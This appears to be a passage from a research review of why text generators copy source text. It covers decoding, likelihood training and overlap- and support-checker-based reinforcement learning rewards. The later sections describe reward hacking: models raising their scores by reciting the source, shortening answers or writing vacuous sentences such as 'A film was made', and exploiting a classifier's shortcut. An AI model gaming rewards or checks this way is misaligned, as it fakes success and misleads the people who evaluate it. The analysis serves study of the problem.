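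Copying did help with unusual words, which a version without the pointer handled poorly. In a story about Nigeria, that version replaced "thwart" with "destabilize", so its output said the new president's administration was confident of destabilising the country's economy. The pointer-generator reproduced the original phrase correctly.

A pointer makes copying easy, but it doesn't fully explain these results, because T5, BART and GPT-2 also copied heavily and have no separate pointer. Kryściński, Paulus and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization*, also found extensive copying in a summariser that they had taught to use its pointer only for names, numbers and words outside its vocabulary. After likelihood training, 33.5% of the four-word sequences in its summaries were absent from the article, compared with about 81% for human summaries and 9.7% for See and colleagues'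 system.

Kryściński and colleagues then added a reward for ROUGE-L, the longest-common-subsequence score, measured against the human summary. The share of new four-word sequences fell from 33.5% to 32.5%, and from 33.6% to 26.3% in a version with an additional language model. The reward therefore increased copying in both versions, but most of the gap between model and human summaries existed before the reward was added.

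### How well the explanation holds up

Yang and colleagues write in their abstract that they "find" that the weak likelihood objective is the main cause of the copying. In their introduction, they more cautiously "posit" a cause. The cautious wording fits their experiments better, because the way a program selects words from the model's probabilities also has a large effect.

Suppose people who have started repeating a source sentence copy the next word too 80% of the time. A model that has learned this habit perfectly gives the next source word a probability of 0.8. If the model samples from these probabilities, it will copy another 15 words only about 3.5% of the time (0.8¹⁵), just as people do. If it always picks the most likely word, it will copy another 15 words every time. A model can therefore copy far more than people do even though it has learned exactly how often they copy.

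Greedy decoding always picks the most likely word. Beam search keeps several partial replies and looks for one with a high total probability, while nucleus sampling picks at random from the most likely words. Yang and colleagues tried all three with the same likelihood-trained BART-large model on familiar topics. The share of degenerate replies was 62.9% with a beam of five, 52.3% with a beam of three, 43.0% with greedy decoding and 20.0% with nucleus sampling. Switching from a beam of five to nucleus sampling therefore removed about two-thirds of the degenerate replies. Training may not account for all the remaining ones either, because this version of nucleus sampling always picks a source word whose probability is above 0.9.

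Training probably contributes as well, because the emphasis it puts on source-related tokens can affect overlap. In *Towards Faithful Dialogs via Focus Learning*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) changed the likelihood loss to make models use the source more. At each position in the human reply, they measured how similar the token's vector was to the average vector of the source text. They then multiplied the model's scores for the possible next tokens by a weight of about 1 where this similarity was zero and up to 5.6 where it was complete. On FaithDial, their T5 model had an F1 overlap with the source of 65.1, against 59.2 for ordinary T5. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because Deng and colleagues took the ordinary T5 score from Dziri and colleagues' paper instead of running that model themselves.

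How much a model copies also depends on the replies used to train it. In Holl-E, a data set of film conversations, 75.7% of the human replies share a 16-gram with the source, partly because some film comments appear both as the source and as the reply. Yang and colleagues measured how far the distribution of source-word use in BART-large's replies differed from the human distribution. The difference was 0.64 on Holl-E and 7.28 on Wizard of Wikipedia. The likelihood-trained model came close to the human level of copying on Holl-E, where copying was the norm, but greatly exceeded it on Wizard of Wikipedia, where people copied only sometimes. This could happen if decoding makes the model always do what people often do, though the two data sets also differ in subject and in how researchers collected them.

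Pretraining is another possible cause. Before fine-tuning on dialogue, BART learned to restore damaged text, a task that consists largely of reproducing the input. GPT-2 learned only to predict the next word of ordinary text. GPT2-large copied less than T5-large but still much more than people did. The two models are similar in size, but T5-large's pretraining also involved repairing damaged text. Yang and colleagues didn't compare these models before and after fine-tuning, so their counts can't show how much of the tendency to copy was present before fine-tuning.

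Counting copied runs of words can show that a model copies more than people do, but not why, because the loss, the training replies, the decoding method and pretraining can all lead to the same copied sentence. Separating these causes requires changing one and keeping the others fixed, as Yang and colleagues did with decoding. The most direct test of their explanation, which they did not run, would be to train the same model with the same loss on two sets of human replies that differ only in how much they borrow from the source. Similarly, researchers can't attribute copying to an overlap reward without knowing how much the model copied before it was trained with that reward.

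### Penalising the likeliest source token

Yang and colleagues' remedy, Multi-level Adaptive Contrastive Learning (MACL), changes the loss in two ways. One is a penalty on individual tokens. At each position in a human reply, the method finds the source token that the model considers most likely, and penalises it if the human wrote something else. If *p* is the probability the model gave to this wrong source token, the penalty is

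−4 × (cos((1 − *p*)π) + 1) × log(1 − *p*).

The cosine term makes the penalty small when the model gives the token a low probability and very large when the probability is high. The penalty is about 0.02 at *p* = 0.1 and about 18 at *p* = 0.9. The method penalises only one source token at each position because a good reply needs words from the source, and penalising all of them would make the model less likely to use the source at all.

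The other change works on whole replies. Yang and colleagues first train a model by ordinary likelihood and use it to generate bad examples. For each conversation, this model writes 32 candidate replies, and they keep the 16 that have the longest common subsequence with the input. They then train a new model to make its internal representation of the input similar to that of the human reply and unlike those of the copied replies. This way, the new model learns from long copies, which it would seldom see if it trained only on human replies.

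With BART-large and a beam of three, MACL reduced degenerate replies from 52.3% to 7.9% on familiar topics, and from 54.8% to 7.8% on topics absent from the training data. On familiar topics, removing the token penalty raised the rate to 37.8%, and removing the contrast between whole replies raised it to 22.5%, so both parts helped. The best earlier method tested, which encourages the model to use new tokens, left 21.4% of replies degenerate. On T5-large, MACL reduced degenerate replies from 69.5% to 10.9%.

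This success does not confirm their account of the cause, because a strong enough penalty on copying should reduce it wherever it came from. The fall in perplexity from 23.8 to 20.9 is more informative. It means that MACL also made the model better at predicting human replies, by giving their words more probability. If ordinary training had already produced the best possible predictions, penalising some of them should have raised perplexity. The fall suggests that the ordinary model was giving source words too much probability in new conversations, and that decoding was not the only problem.

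BLEU-1, the single-word version of BLEU, worsened slightly, from 23.7 to 22.5. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the metric favouring source words. In their example, a user says the footballer Thierry Henry is one of their favourite players and asks for the other speaker's opinion. The human wizard answered that he was good and is a retired French professional footballer. The likelihood-trained model copied most of the source sentence, including Henry's coaching job with the Belgian national team. Eight of its 26 words match the human reply, which gives a BLEU-1 of 30.8. The MACL model generated a reply that it loved him too, that he was a great forward, and that he was born on a given date. This reply scored 17.7, although it is the only one of the two model outputs that answers the question.

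In the human evaluation, five annotators compared pairs of replies in 100 contexts, half of them on unfamiliar topics. Yang and colleagues did not include the ordinary likelihood-trained model. The closest substitute is SimCTG, an earlier method that produced degenerate replies at the same rate as that model (52.6%). The annotators judged MACL's reply more coherent with the conversation in 35.2% of comparisons and SimCTG's in 5.0%, and the rest were ties. They also preferred MACL for making them want to continue the conversation, by 45.2% to 8.4%. SimCTG was slightly ahead on the amount of knowledge in the reply, by 25.0% to 22.0%. MACL's advantage in coherence was smaller against the two other methods, which copied less than SimCTG, at 22.8% to 6.8% and 22.0% to 4.0%.

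In most cases, people preferred the replies with less copying or saw no difference. It is unclear whether the replies were equally faithful, because neither the human evaluation nor the automatic scores measured whether the source supported them. In the Henry example, the source supports the date of birth and the playing position, but not the word "great" or the model's claim to love him. Even the improved replies could be awkward. In the conversation about the train, MACL's reply has an LCS share of 0.60, which is below the threshold for a degenerate reply, but it changes the subject abruptly. It agrees with the user about the scenery and then describes *Blue Skies* as "also" a comedy film.

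### Rewriting the human replies

Personal claims like the one about Henry are common in the training data. Dziri and colleagues found that 71.4% of the human replies in Wizard of Wikipedia contained something the source did not support, while 20.9% were faithful. Nearly all of the faithful replies only stated facts. A model trained on this data therefore learns from many replies that invent personal experiences and fewer that stick closely to the source.

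Dziri and colleagues created FaithDial by paying crowdworkers to rewrite the unsuitable replies. The workers had to remove unsupported content, paraphrase the source without copying segments of it, and admit when the source did not answer the question. Automatic checks looked for copied text. The workers changed 84.7% of the wizard's replies in the conversations they received, and in a separate check of 500 rewritten replies, people judged 94.4% to be faithful. In one conversation, a user who is afraid of sharks asks whether the wizard surfs. The wizard originally claimed to love surfing. In the rewritten reply, it says that a bot can't surf, sympathises about the sharks and describes surfing in mostly new words, but it keeps a seven-word phrase from the source about the face of the wave.

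The rewritten replies had about the same coverage as the originals, but their density was consistently low, whereas the originals often had high density. The workers still used words from the source but copied them in shorter runs, and their edits made the replies much more faithful.

FaithDial comes close to the missing test of Yang and colleagues' explanation, because Dziri and colleagues trained the same T5 model by likelihood once on the original replies and once on the workers' rewritten ones. On the FaithDial test conversations, the model trained on the original replies had an F1 overlap with the source of 61.7, and the other had 59.2. The difference is small, but the rewriting had mainly shortened the copied runs, and F1 doesn't measure their length. Dziri and colleagues did not report density for the models' replies.

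Human raters judged 200 replies from each model and scored the faithful ones from 1 to 4 for abstractiveness, meaning how freely they reworded the source. Training on the rewritten replies raised average abstractiveness from 1.95 to 2.43 and cooperativeness from 2.97 to 3.63, and reduced the proportion of hallucinated replies from 55.8% to 23.2%. The type of reply in the training data therefore affects how a likelihood-trained model uses its source. These results don't isolate the effect of copying, because the workers also removed personal claims and added questions and acknowledgements. FaithDial's training set is also smaller, with 4,094 conversations compared with 18,430 in the original.

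Dziri and colleagues also tested CTRL, which steers the model towards the source by adding control tokens to the input. The tokens specify an objective style, overlap with the source and content that the source supports. On FaithDial, CTRL raised T5's F1 overlap with the source from 59.2 to 62.2 and lowered hallucination slightly, from 23.2% to 20.8%. Abstractiveness dropped to 1.42 and cooperativeness to 2.55. Another version of T5 learned to tell faithful replies from hallucinated ones. Its overlap was lower, at 55.8, and it hallucinated in 19.9% of replies and received the best ratings for abstractiveness (2.92) and cooperativeness (3.79). The two versions were about equally faithful, although CTRL used much more of the source's wording.

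### Counts from newer models

All of these dialogue models are old and small by current standards. Yang and colleagues tested MACL only on models with fewer than a billion parameters and left larger ones for future work. Current assistants are also trained further after they learn to predict text, and they can follow instructions about wording. The copying rates from 2023 are therefore not estimates of how often a current assistant copies.

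Some more recent work counts shared n-grams, but the tasks can raise or lower the overlap. *Project Alexandria* (2025) used language models to turn scientific abstracts into "knowledge units", which were meant to keep the facts but not the authors' wording. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, fewer than 3% of 5-grams overlapped with the abstract, even among the 5% of cases with the most overlap. Qwen-2.5 had noticeably more overlap in those cases. Many of the longest matches were stock phrases of scientific writing.

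*EvidenT* (2026) describes an assistant for companies that uses a filter to remove unsupported content from its answers. The remaining text is almost entirely verbatim, so nearly all the 10-grams in an answer also occur in the source documents. This copying is deliberate and lets employees trace an answer to its source.

We can't tell from either system how often a current model would copy a source sentence verbatim in casual conversation. The prompt can also change how often a model copies. Pham and colleagues tell their models to answer "in your own words", so the copying they measure before reward training reflects both this instruction and the model's tendency to copy.

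## Reinforcement learning with overlap rewards

Du and Ji measured the same model before and after training with an overlap reward, which helps to separate the reward's effect from copying the model had already learned. They fine-tuned T5-base (about 220 million parameters) on human replies, then trained it further with PPO and a reward made from two similarity scores. On FaithDial, the average knowledge F1 of its replies rose from 75.5 to 94.7 out of 100, and Du and Ji concluded that the model had learned to copy the source text. On MultiDoc2Dial, which has longer source texts, the same method hardly changed knowledge F1 and brought the replies closer to the human ones.

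### Blending two similarity scores

The first part of the reward is SacreBLEU, a standardised version of BLEU, which compares the response with the reference. The second is BERTScore, which compares the response with the source text. A single coefficient balances the two. The model receives the combined score once, at the end of its response, while the KL penalty applies at every token.

Du and Ji wanted the balance to reflect human judgement without collecting thousands of ratings. For each data set, they had two larger models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5-turbo, write 25 pairs of replies, and asked one expert to choose the better reply in each pair. They then picked the coefficient for which the reward's rankings correlated best with the expert's choices. The coefficient was 0.04 for MultiDoc2Dial and 0.92 for FaithDial, so the rewards for the two data sets were very different.

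Neither reward agreed closely with the expert. The correlations were 0.23 on MultiDoc2Dial and 0.29 on FaithDial, and these were the highest values a search over coefficients found. With 25 pairs, a correlation must reach about 0.40 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level. In the one pair that Du and Ji print, a user asks whether the other speaker has heard of Chevrolet, and both replies say yes and describe the brand mostly in their own words. If the other pairs were similar, the expert rarely saw a reply that recited the source, so the comparisons could not have been used to tune the reward to penalise recitation.

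### Short and long source texts

The table shows Du and Ji's results on the test conversations. The first two scores compare the replies with the human references, and the next two with the source texts. The "classifier reward" was used in a separate experiment and came from a model trained to recognise human replies.

| Data set and training | SacreBLEU | ROUGE-L | BERTScore with source | Knowledge F1 | Sum |
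|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial, likelihood only | 13.7 | 39.6 | 95.1 | 75.5 | 223.9 |
| FaithDial, blended reward | 12.8 | 37.0 | 98.8 | 94.7 | 243.2 |
| FaithDial, classifier reward | 11.9 | 36.8 | 92.1 | 52.1 | 192.7 |
| MultiDoc2Dial, likelihood only | 25.4 | 41.1 | 91.1 | 51.6 | 209.2 |
| MultiDoc2Dial, blended reward | 31.2 | 43.3 | 91.5 | 51.8 | 217.7 |
| MultiDoc2Dial, classifier reward | 30.5 | 42.6 | 90.7 | 47.1 | 210.8 |

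Source texts in FaithDial average 27 tokens. For a source of that length, a reply must contain at least about 24 of its tokens to reach a knowledge F1 of 94.7, compared with about 16 for the starting score of 75.5. Du and Ji didn't count copied runs, but a fluent reply that scores 94.7 almost certainly repeats most of the source sentence. The model with that score wrote the near-verbatim reply to the would-be accountant.

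The KL penalty does little to prevent this, because the starting model is already likely to copy. Suppose that, once it has begun a source sentence, the starting model gives the next source word a probability of 0.8. A model that always continues the copy then incurs a penalty of −ln 0.8, or about 0.22, per word, before multiplying by the penalty's coefficient. Always choosing a word with a starting probability of 0.1 incurs a penalty of 2.3. Departing from the source to discuss the user's plans could therefore be penalised more than finishing the sentence.

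Du and Ji attribute the contrast between the data sets to the content of their source texts. In FaithDial, the source contains only the information the reply needs. In MultiDoc2Dial, it averages 106 tokens, many irrelevant to the question. For instance, the passage about learner permits also lists parks, bridges and parkways where learners may not drive. If a human reply has 20 words, all from the source, reciting a 27-word source would give a unigram precision of 20/27, or 0.74, against that reply, while reciting a 106-word source would give 20/106, or 0.19. The reference score therefore discourages full recitation much more when the source is long, and it can help the model learn which part of the passage matters.

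The model trained on MultiDoc2Dial still copied after reinforcement learning, at least in the example that Du and Ji print. Before the training, it told a user who asked about driving unsupervised, "Yes, you may not drive unless accompanied", and later continued into an irrelevant sentence about motorcycles. After training with the blended reward, it answered "No" and then repeated the next 26 words from the relevant part of the passage. This reply is correct and useful, although its density is about 25. The reward seems to have led the model to copy more relevant text.

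Human replies in MultiDoc2Dial sometimes copy the source too. In one example, a user asks how to apply for Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, and the human reply consists of 23 consecutive words from the source. In such cases, a model that copies the right passage also matches the reference. The workers who rewrote FaithDial's replies were told to paraphrase, so matching the reference conflicts with matching the source more often. The contrast between the datasets may therefore depend on how people wrote the references as well as on the length of the sources. The coefficients also differed, and Du and Ji did not vary these factors separately, for example by adding irrelevant sentences to the FaithDial sources. Their results are therefore consistent with the explanation based on length but do not isolate the effect of length.

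### What lowered the reference scores

According to Du and Ji, copying on FaithDial made the replies more faithful but less similar to the references. ROUGE-L fell from 39.6 to 37.0 as the model copied more. But the classifier reward lowered ROUGE-L slightly further, to 36.8, while reducing knowledge F1 to 52.1, so copying can't explain the drop in ROUGE-L under that reward.

None of the models trained with reinforcement learning on FaithDial matched the starting model on either reference score in the test conversations, not even the one rewarded only for SacreBLEU against the reference. PPO or overfitting to the training references may have reduced similarity to the references somewhat, whatever the reward was. The increase in copying is much larger and clearer than its effect on the reference scores.

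The results of training on only one of the two scores are hard to interpret. Du and Ji tried other settings of the coefficient on FaithDial, including each score alone, and knowledge F1 ranged from 54.5 to 92.3. They say that a single score produces good performance in only one respect, but the model with a knowledge F1 of 54.5 was worse than the starting model in all four columns of the results table.

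Their printed examples raise a further doubt, because either the training on source similarity failed or the labels are swapped. The model labelled as trained only for similarity to the source answered the question about learner permits with "Yes", a word that does not occur in the source. The one labelled as trained only for similarity to the reference copied a long passage about New York parks and parkways. The short reply beginning "Ah, accounting is called" has the same label as "Yes", so it is weak evidence that a reward for source similarity alone can fail to produce copying.

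### Ranking the copying model first

Du and Ji rank their models by the sum of the four test scores, which puts the copying model first on FaithDial. The blended reward raised this sum by 19.3 points. Knowledge F1 alone rose by 19.2 points and BERTScore rose by 3.7, while the two reference scores fell by a combined 3.5.

When a reward adds several scores together, the score that varies most has the most influence. Among the models tested on FaithDial, SacreBLEU varied by about 2 points and ROUGE-L by about 3, while knowledge F1 varied by more than 40. A program that printed the source would get 200 points from the two scores that compare the output with the source. It could then beat the starting model's total with only 24 points from the scores that compare the output with the reference, less than half of the starting model's 53.

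The sum doesn't make copying the best possible behaviour, because a model that always reproduced the human reply would also get 200 points, from the reference scores, plus any points for overlap with the source. But the best SacreBLEU on FaithDial was below 14, so this possibility didn't affect the comparison.

Du and Ji used the same kind of total to choose the final model. Every 100 updates, they tested the model on a separate set of conversations, and they kept the version with the highest total of accuracy and faithfulness. Like the training reward, this rule favoured copying, so it would probably have rejected a version that copied less and scored better on the references.

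Their evaluation measured each reply's similarity to one human reply, but did not directly measure whether it suited the conversation. *CHARP* (2024), a study of whether dialogue models use conversation history, also reports similarity to the reference and BERTScore against the source for models trained on FaithDial, and adds a hallucination classifier. That classifier would be unlikely to flag a sentence copied from the source, because the source supports it. Asking people whether each reply answered the user's last message would have shown how much the copying hurt the replies' relevance.

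### A learned reward that reduced overlap

For comparison, Du and Ji also used a reward that was not based on an overlap formula. They trained RoBERTa-base, a pretrained language model, to distinguish human replies from those of the likelihood-trained model. The classifier received the conversation history and the source text as well as the reply, so in principle it could detect when a reply ignored the user. They then rewarded the dialogue model for replies that the classifier labelled as human.

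The classifier was 96% accurate on the FaithDial test set and 89% accurate on MultiDoc2Dial. Yet on FaithDial it produced the model with the lowest score in every column of the main comparison. It did better on MultiDoc2Dial, where it was less accurate, raising SacreBLEU from 25.4 to 30.5 but lowering knowledge F1 by 4.6 points.

Du and Ji suggest that the FaithDial classifier had learned a shortcut, such as the n-gram overlap between reply and source. Likelihood-trained models copy more than people do, so high overlap is a good sign that a reply came from the model. A classifier could reach high accuracy from overlap alone, without learning what makes an answer good. The dialogue model could then increase its reward by using fewer source words, even if its replies were no better. Its knowledge F1 fell by 23 points, which fits this explanation, but Du and Ji did not test whether the classifier's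 judgements varied with overlap.

The classifier's high test accuracy was also a poor guide to its value as a reward, because it measured how well the classifier separated human replies from those of the starting model. During PPO, the dialogue model writes replies that belong to neither group, and the classifier still has to score them. If the classifier relies on one clue, PPO will train the dialogue model to score well on that clue. An overlap metric and a learned reward can therefore change copying in opposite directions, and neither change guarantees a better reply. Du and Ji had no human ratings, so their "worst" means furthest from the references and the sources.

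### Rewarding selected human replies

Another experiment tested models on FaithDial and measured density directly. *Leftover Lunch* (Baheti, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Advantage-Leftover Lunch RL (A-LoL), which trains a model on existing replies without generating new ones. The method first estimates the expected reward of a likelihood-trained model in each conversation. The advantage of a human reply is its reward minus this estimate. Training discards replies with a negative advantage and gives more weight to those with a larger advantage, adjusting for how far the model's probability of each reply has moved from its starting value.

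Baheti and colleagues trained DialoGPT-medium, a dialogue model with 355 million parameters, on Wizard of Wikipedia, on FaithDial, and on both together. Their reward was the sum of four scores: a classifier's estimate that the source supports the reply, a fluency score, an estimate of how engaging the reply is, and a score for using distinctive words. None of these measures overlap with the source. They reported coverage and density because they knew such dialogue models sometimes copy the source verbatim.

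The models trained on Wizard of Wikipedia copied more than those trained on the other two sets. A-LoL lowered average density compared with likelihood training and with other methods that used the same reward on the same human replies, so the four scores alone can't account for the reduction. Unlike those methods, A-LoL uses advantages and discards replies. It rejected 39% of the training replies in Wizard of Wikipedia but only 10% in FaithDial. It may have removed many of the replies that would have taught the model to copy, though Baheti and colleagues did not report the density of the discarded replies.

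A model that learns only from human replies also has fewer chances to find an extreme way of getting reward. If nobody in the data recites a whole source text, the method can't reinforce complete recitation, whereas PPO can reinforce it as soon as the model samples an example. On a separate task, replying to Reddit comments, Baheti and colleagues used PPO with the sum of five scores as the reward. The model wrote generic replies that scored well on fluency, safety and distinctive wording, but it neglected engagement and likely upvotes. Du and Ji's model similarly gained most from the part of its reward that was easiest to raise.

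A-LoL shows that training with a reward can coincide with less copying, the opposite of Du and Ji's result. The two experiments used different starting models, rewards and algorithms, so we cannot tell from them which of these matters most.

### ROUGE rewards in summarisation

Researchers had been training summarisers with overlap rewards for several years before these dialogue experiments, and the best-known early failure was bad writing. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017), Paulus, Xiong and Socher trained a model to summarise news articles, using ROUGE-L against the human summary as the reward. ROUGE-L rose from 35.5 after likelihood training to 39.1 after reinforcement learning, but human ratings out of 10 fell from 6.76 to 4.18 for readability and from 7.14 to 6.32 for relevance. The summaries often ended in short, truncated sentences.

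Paulus and colleagues largely solved the problem by combining the reward with the ordinary likelihood loss. The combined model had a ROUGE-L of 36.9, lower than the model trained on the reward alone, but its readability score of 7.04 was the highest of the three models. Likelihood training keeps the model's output close to complete human sentences, which the overlap score does not require.

This experiment shows that a model can increase its overlap with the reference by writing badly, but it provides little evidence about copying from the article. Kryściński and colleagues' later summariser copied somewhat more after they added a ROUGE-L reward, which is better evidence that rewarding similarity to a reference can increase copying.

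Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, questioned whether ROUGE was worth maximising, as they found that summaries with high ROUGE scores often received low human ratings. Using ratings of 2,500 summaries, they trained a reward model that reads the article and the summary and needs no reference summary. Human raters preferred summaries from a system trained with this reward to those from systems trained with ROUGE. This preference concerns overall quality, so it doesn't show whether the ROUGE-trained systems copied more.

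*Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* (2020), by Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, tested ROUGE without using it to train the model. For each Reddit post, they sampled many summaries and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score, and they did the same with reward models trained on human comparisons. As they sampled more summaries per post, human approval of the summaries selected by ROUGE peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, than approval of those selected by the reward models. Since the summariser never changed, the difference arose because ROUGE was worse at picking out the summaries people liked, not because reinforcement learning failed.

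They also found that ROUGE became less useful as the summaries improved. It agreed with human choices about 57% of the time when comparing summaries from likelihood-trained models, but about 50% of the time, no better than chance, for summaries from models trained on human feedback. Again, these figures don't separate copied summaries from paraphrased ones.

A reward based on human judgement can produce copying. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2 with a reward model learned from 60,000 human comparisons of summaries. The resulting models mostly copied whole sentences and skipped irrelevant introductions. Their summaries earned reasonable ROUGE scores, and human labellers rated them very highly. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that the labellers relied on simple rules of thumb. Checking a paraphrase against an article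 takes effort, and copied sentences are usually accurate and read well.

That reward included no overlap metric, so the result suggests that models can learn to copy without being rewarded for matching words. The copying may not always have been a mistake, because a well-chosen set of sentences can be a good summary. The raters may have wanted extracts, or they may have preferred them only because errors in paraphrases were easier to penalise than a failure to condense.

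### Rewards based on good references

*BLEUBERI* (2025) had more success with an overlap reward, under different conditions. It uses BLEU to train language models to follow general instructions. It finds that, given high-quality reference answers, BLEU matches human preferences about as well as strong reward models do. It then selects challenging instructions and trains on them using GRPO, with BLEU against the references as the reward. The resulting models were competitive with models trained using a learned reward, across four benchmarks and three starting models. People also judged their answers to be about as good.

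The tasks and references differ from those that gave poor results for ROUGE, so the findings don't necessarily conflict. The references in Stiennon and colleagues' data were summaries that Reddit users wrote for their own posts, which vary in quality. *BLEUBERI* relies on good references, which can come from existing data sets or from other models. General instructions also often come without a source text. A model asked to plan a holiday can't get a high BLEU score by copying the request, because a good plan contains mostly other words. Success on such tasks doesn't show that the same reward would discourage copying when the prompt includes a relevant passage.

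The choice of comparison text can reverse what training reinforces. Suppose GRPO samples four replies to the would-be accountant, all of which appear in Du and Ji's paper. The table gives each reply's advantage when the reward is token F1 with the source text and when it is token F1 with the human reference.

| Reply | Advantage, rewarding overlap with source | Advantage, rewarding overlap with reference |
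|---|---|---|
| Near-verbatim copy | +0.97 | −0.68 |
| Reply before reinforcement learning | +0.50 | −0.26 |
| Reply opening "I see, did you know that" | +0.19 | −0.76 |
| Short reply ("Ah, accounting is …") | −1.66 | +1.70 |

With the source reward, GRPO would make the copy more likely and the short reply much less likely. The reference reward would have the opposite effect, although both rewards use the same formula and count the same kind of match.

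The difference arises because the model can see the source text but has to predict the reference. It can earn the maximum reward for overlap with the source without understanding the question. To earn a high reward for overlap with the reference, it has to write something close to a competent person's answer, which depends on the user's message.

This advantage depends on the quality of the reference. In the accounting exchange, the reply with the most conversational opening gets the lowest reference reward. A reference like the 23-word Medicare reply would teach the model to copy.

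In some systems, a reference reward cannot increase copying. *LexLattice* (2026) describes a summariser that builds its output from whole paragraphs of the document. After training it to imitate a target selection of paragraphs, the researchers apply reinforcement learning to see whether there is room for improvement. They sample four extracts of each document and score each one by the mean of three ROUGE F1 scores against the reference summary. An extract's advantage depends on how far its reward exceeds the average of the other three. This method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, is closely related to GRPO. Every extract consists of copied text and must fit the same word budget, so the reward can only influence which paragraphs the system selects.

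Unlike source rewards, reference rewards require a good answer to every training question. *BLEUBERI* reduces the work of supplying these answers by using ones from other models, but a developer with a large collection of documents and user questions may have no answers at all. Comparing each response with its source text then takes much less work, although it again rewards copying.

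## Reinforcement learning with support-checker rewards

A developer without reference answers can also use a support checker as the reward. In the version that Pham and colleagues study, a sentence passes if the checker puts the probability of support at 0.5 or more, and the reward for an answer is

*R* = (sentences that pass) / (sentences in the answer).

This reward should be fairer to paraphrases than an overlap score. In the accounting exchange, the near-verbatim copy had a knowledge F1 of 0.98 and the human reply had 0.40. Each is a single sentence that the source supports, so an accurate checker would give both the maximum reward of 1. Reciting more of the source wouldn't increase the reward.

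Other researchers have combined support rewards with additional ones. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) splits a model's reasoning into sentences, rewards each one that the evidence entails, and also rewards a correct final answer. Open questions rarely have one correct answer, so support may be the only thing the reward measures. In a preprint from October 2026, Pham and colleagues report that models trained this way still learn to copy, or find other ways to raise the score without answering better, which researchers call reward hacking.

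### Why copying still raises the reward

Pham and colleagues count a sentence as copied if at least half of its words lie in verbatim matches of five or more words with the source, and as authored otherwise. Suppose an answer has *n* sentences, *n*_c of them copied and *n*_a authored. Let *s*_c and *s*_a be the shares of copied and authored sentences that pass the checker. The number of passing sentences is then *n*_c *s*_c + *n*_a *s*_a. Dividing by *n*, and writing *ρ* for the copied share *n*_c / *n*, gives

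*R* = *ρ* *s*_c + (1 − *ρ*) *s*_a = *s*_a + *ρ*(*s*_c − *s*_a).

If copied sentences pass the support checker more often than authored ones, the mean reward *R* rises with the copied fraction *ρ*. With pass rates of *s*_a = 0.80 for authored sentences and *s*_c = 0.95 for copied ones, raising *ρ* from 0.4 to 0.8 increases *R* from 0.86 to 0.92, although the model writes no better than before. To gain as much without copying more, the model would have to halve the failure rate of its own sentences, raising *s*_a to 0.90.

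Real models show a gap of similar size. Pham and colleagues sampled eight answers per question from four open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. On ASQA, the checker accepted 95.8% of the sentences that Qwen3.5-9B copied and 84.7% of those it authored. For every model on each of four data sets, authored sentences failed 1.8 to 8.1 times as often as copied ones. Among answers to the same question, those with more copied text tended to score higher, so picking the highest-scoring of the eight raised the copy share (the share of words in verbatim matches) even without training.

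Part of this gap could come from bias in the checker, because entailment models tend to accept statements that repeat the source's words. But a gap also appears in RAGTruth, a collection of model responses in which human annotators marked the unsupported passages. There, 12.2% of authored sentences contained an error, compared with 1.9% of copied ones. Copying does reduce unsupported statements, so even a perfect checker would reward it.

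A better checker does reduce a different kind of reward hacking, in which the model exploits the checker's mistakes. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to satisfy lists of criteria for medical and scientific answers. At intervals, they took the criteria that the training checker had newly marked as satisfied and had three stronger models judge the same answers. During medical training, the share of these criteria that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% with a weak checker and stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one. Copying is harder to reduce this way because the checker is right to accept a copied sentence.

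### What the models learned

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on questions from ASQA and RAGTruth, using *R* as the reward. The table gives the results on 948 other ASQA questions. Exact match is the percentage of ASQA's short reference answers that appear in the model's answer. A vacuous sentence is one that the checker accepts when given only the question, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The vacuous column gives the percentage of supported authored sentences that are vacuous.

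| Training | Reward | Exact match | Copy share | Refusals | Words | Vacuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 45.5 | 38.8% | 6.1% | 73.5 | 21.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 27.6 | 72.8% | 0.0% | 13.7 | 18.1% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 41.8 | 39.2% | 14.7% | 60.0 | 28.5% |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 20.2 | 11.8% | 64.5% | 36.9 | 67.4% |
| DPO | 94.6 | 41.8 | 53.4% | 1.7% | 55.7 | 16.9% |
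| DPO, pairs matched for copying | 90.4 | 43.8 | 44.9% | 6.1% | 59.7 | 21.5% |

GRPO without a penalty raised the reward from 87.1 to 98.9 and the copy share from 38.8% to 72.8%. Of the final answers, 81% contained no authored sentence, even though the model was prompted to use its own words. The answers also shrank from about 74 words to 14. Multiplying the average length by the average copy share suggests that the model copied fewer words per answer than before but wrote almost none of its own. By this estimate, a typical answer went from about 29 copied words and 45 others to 10 copied words and 4 others.

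The decomposition explains the copying but not the shortening. *R* is the share of sentences that pass, so deleting a failing sentence also increases it. For example, removing the one failing sentence from a three-sentence answer raises *R* from 0.67 to 1. This shortening probably accounts for much of the fall in exact match from 45.5 to 27.6, because a 14-word answer has little room for the several short answers that an ASQA question can have.

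Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) saw the same shortening in *From Refuse to Richness*, where they rewarded a 4-billion-parameter model only when every sentence in its answer had support. On questions with a supplied document, the proportion of fully supported answers rose from 46% to 86%, according to one of their two judges. The number of factual sentences per answer fell from 9.7 to 4.6, and coverage of the expected points fell from 65% to 46%. When the reward also included coverage and a comparison with the starting model's answer, 61% of answers had full support and coverage rose to 79%. Wang and colleagues did not measure copying, so their results don't show whether the shorter answers contained more of it.

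A model can also reach a high reward without copying. When Pham and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO and no penalty, its copy share on ASQA fell from 45.5% to 4.6%. The model ended up producing sentences such as "A film was made" and "A song was released", which earned a reward of 99.8 and an exact match of 0.5. They report training without a penalty for only this model and one other, with one run each. The runs show that *R* is easy to exploit, but not that copying is the usual result.

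### Penalties and preference pairs

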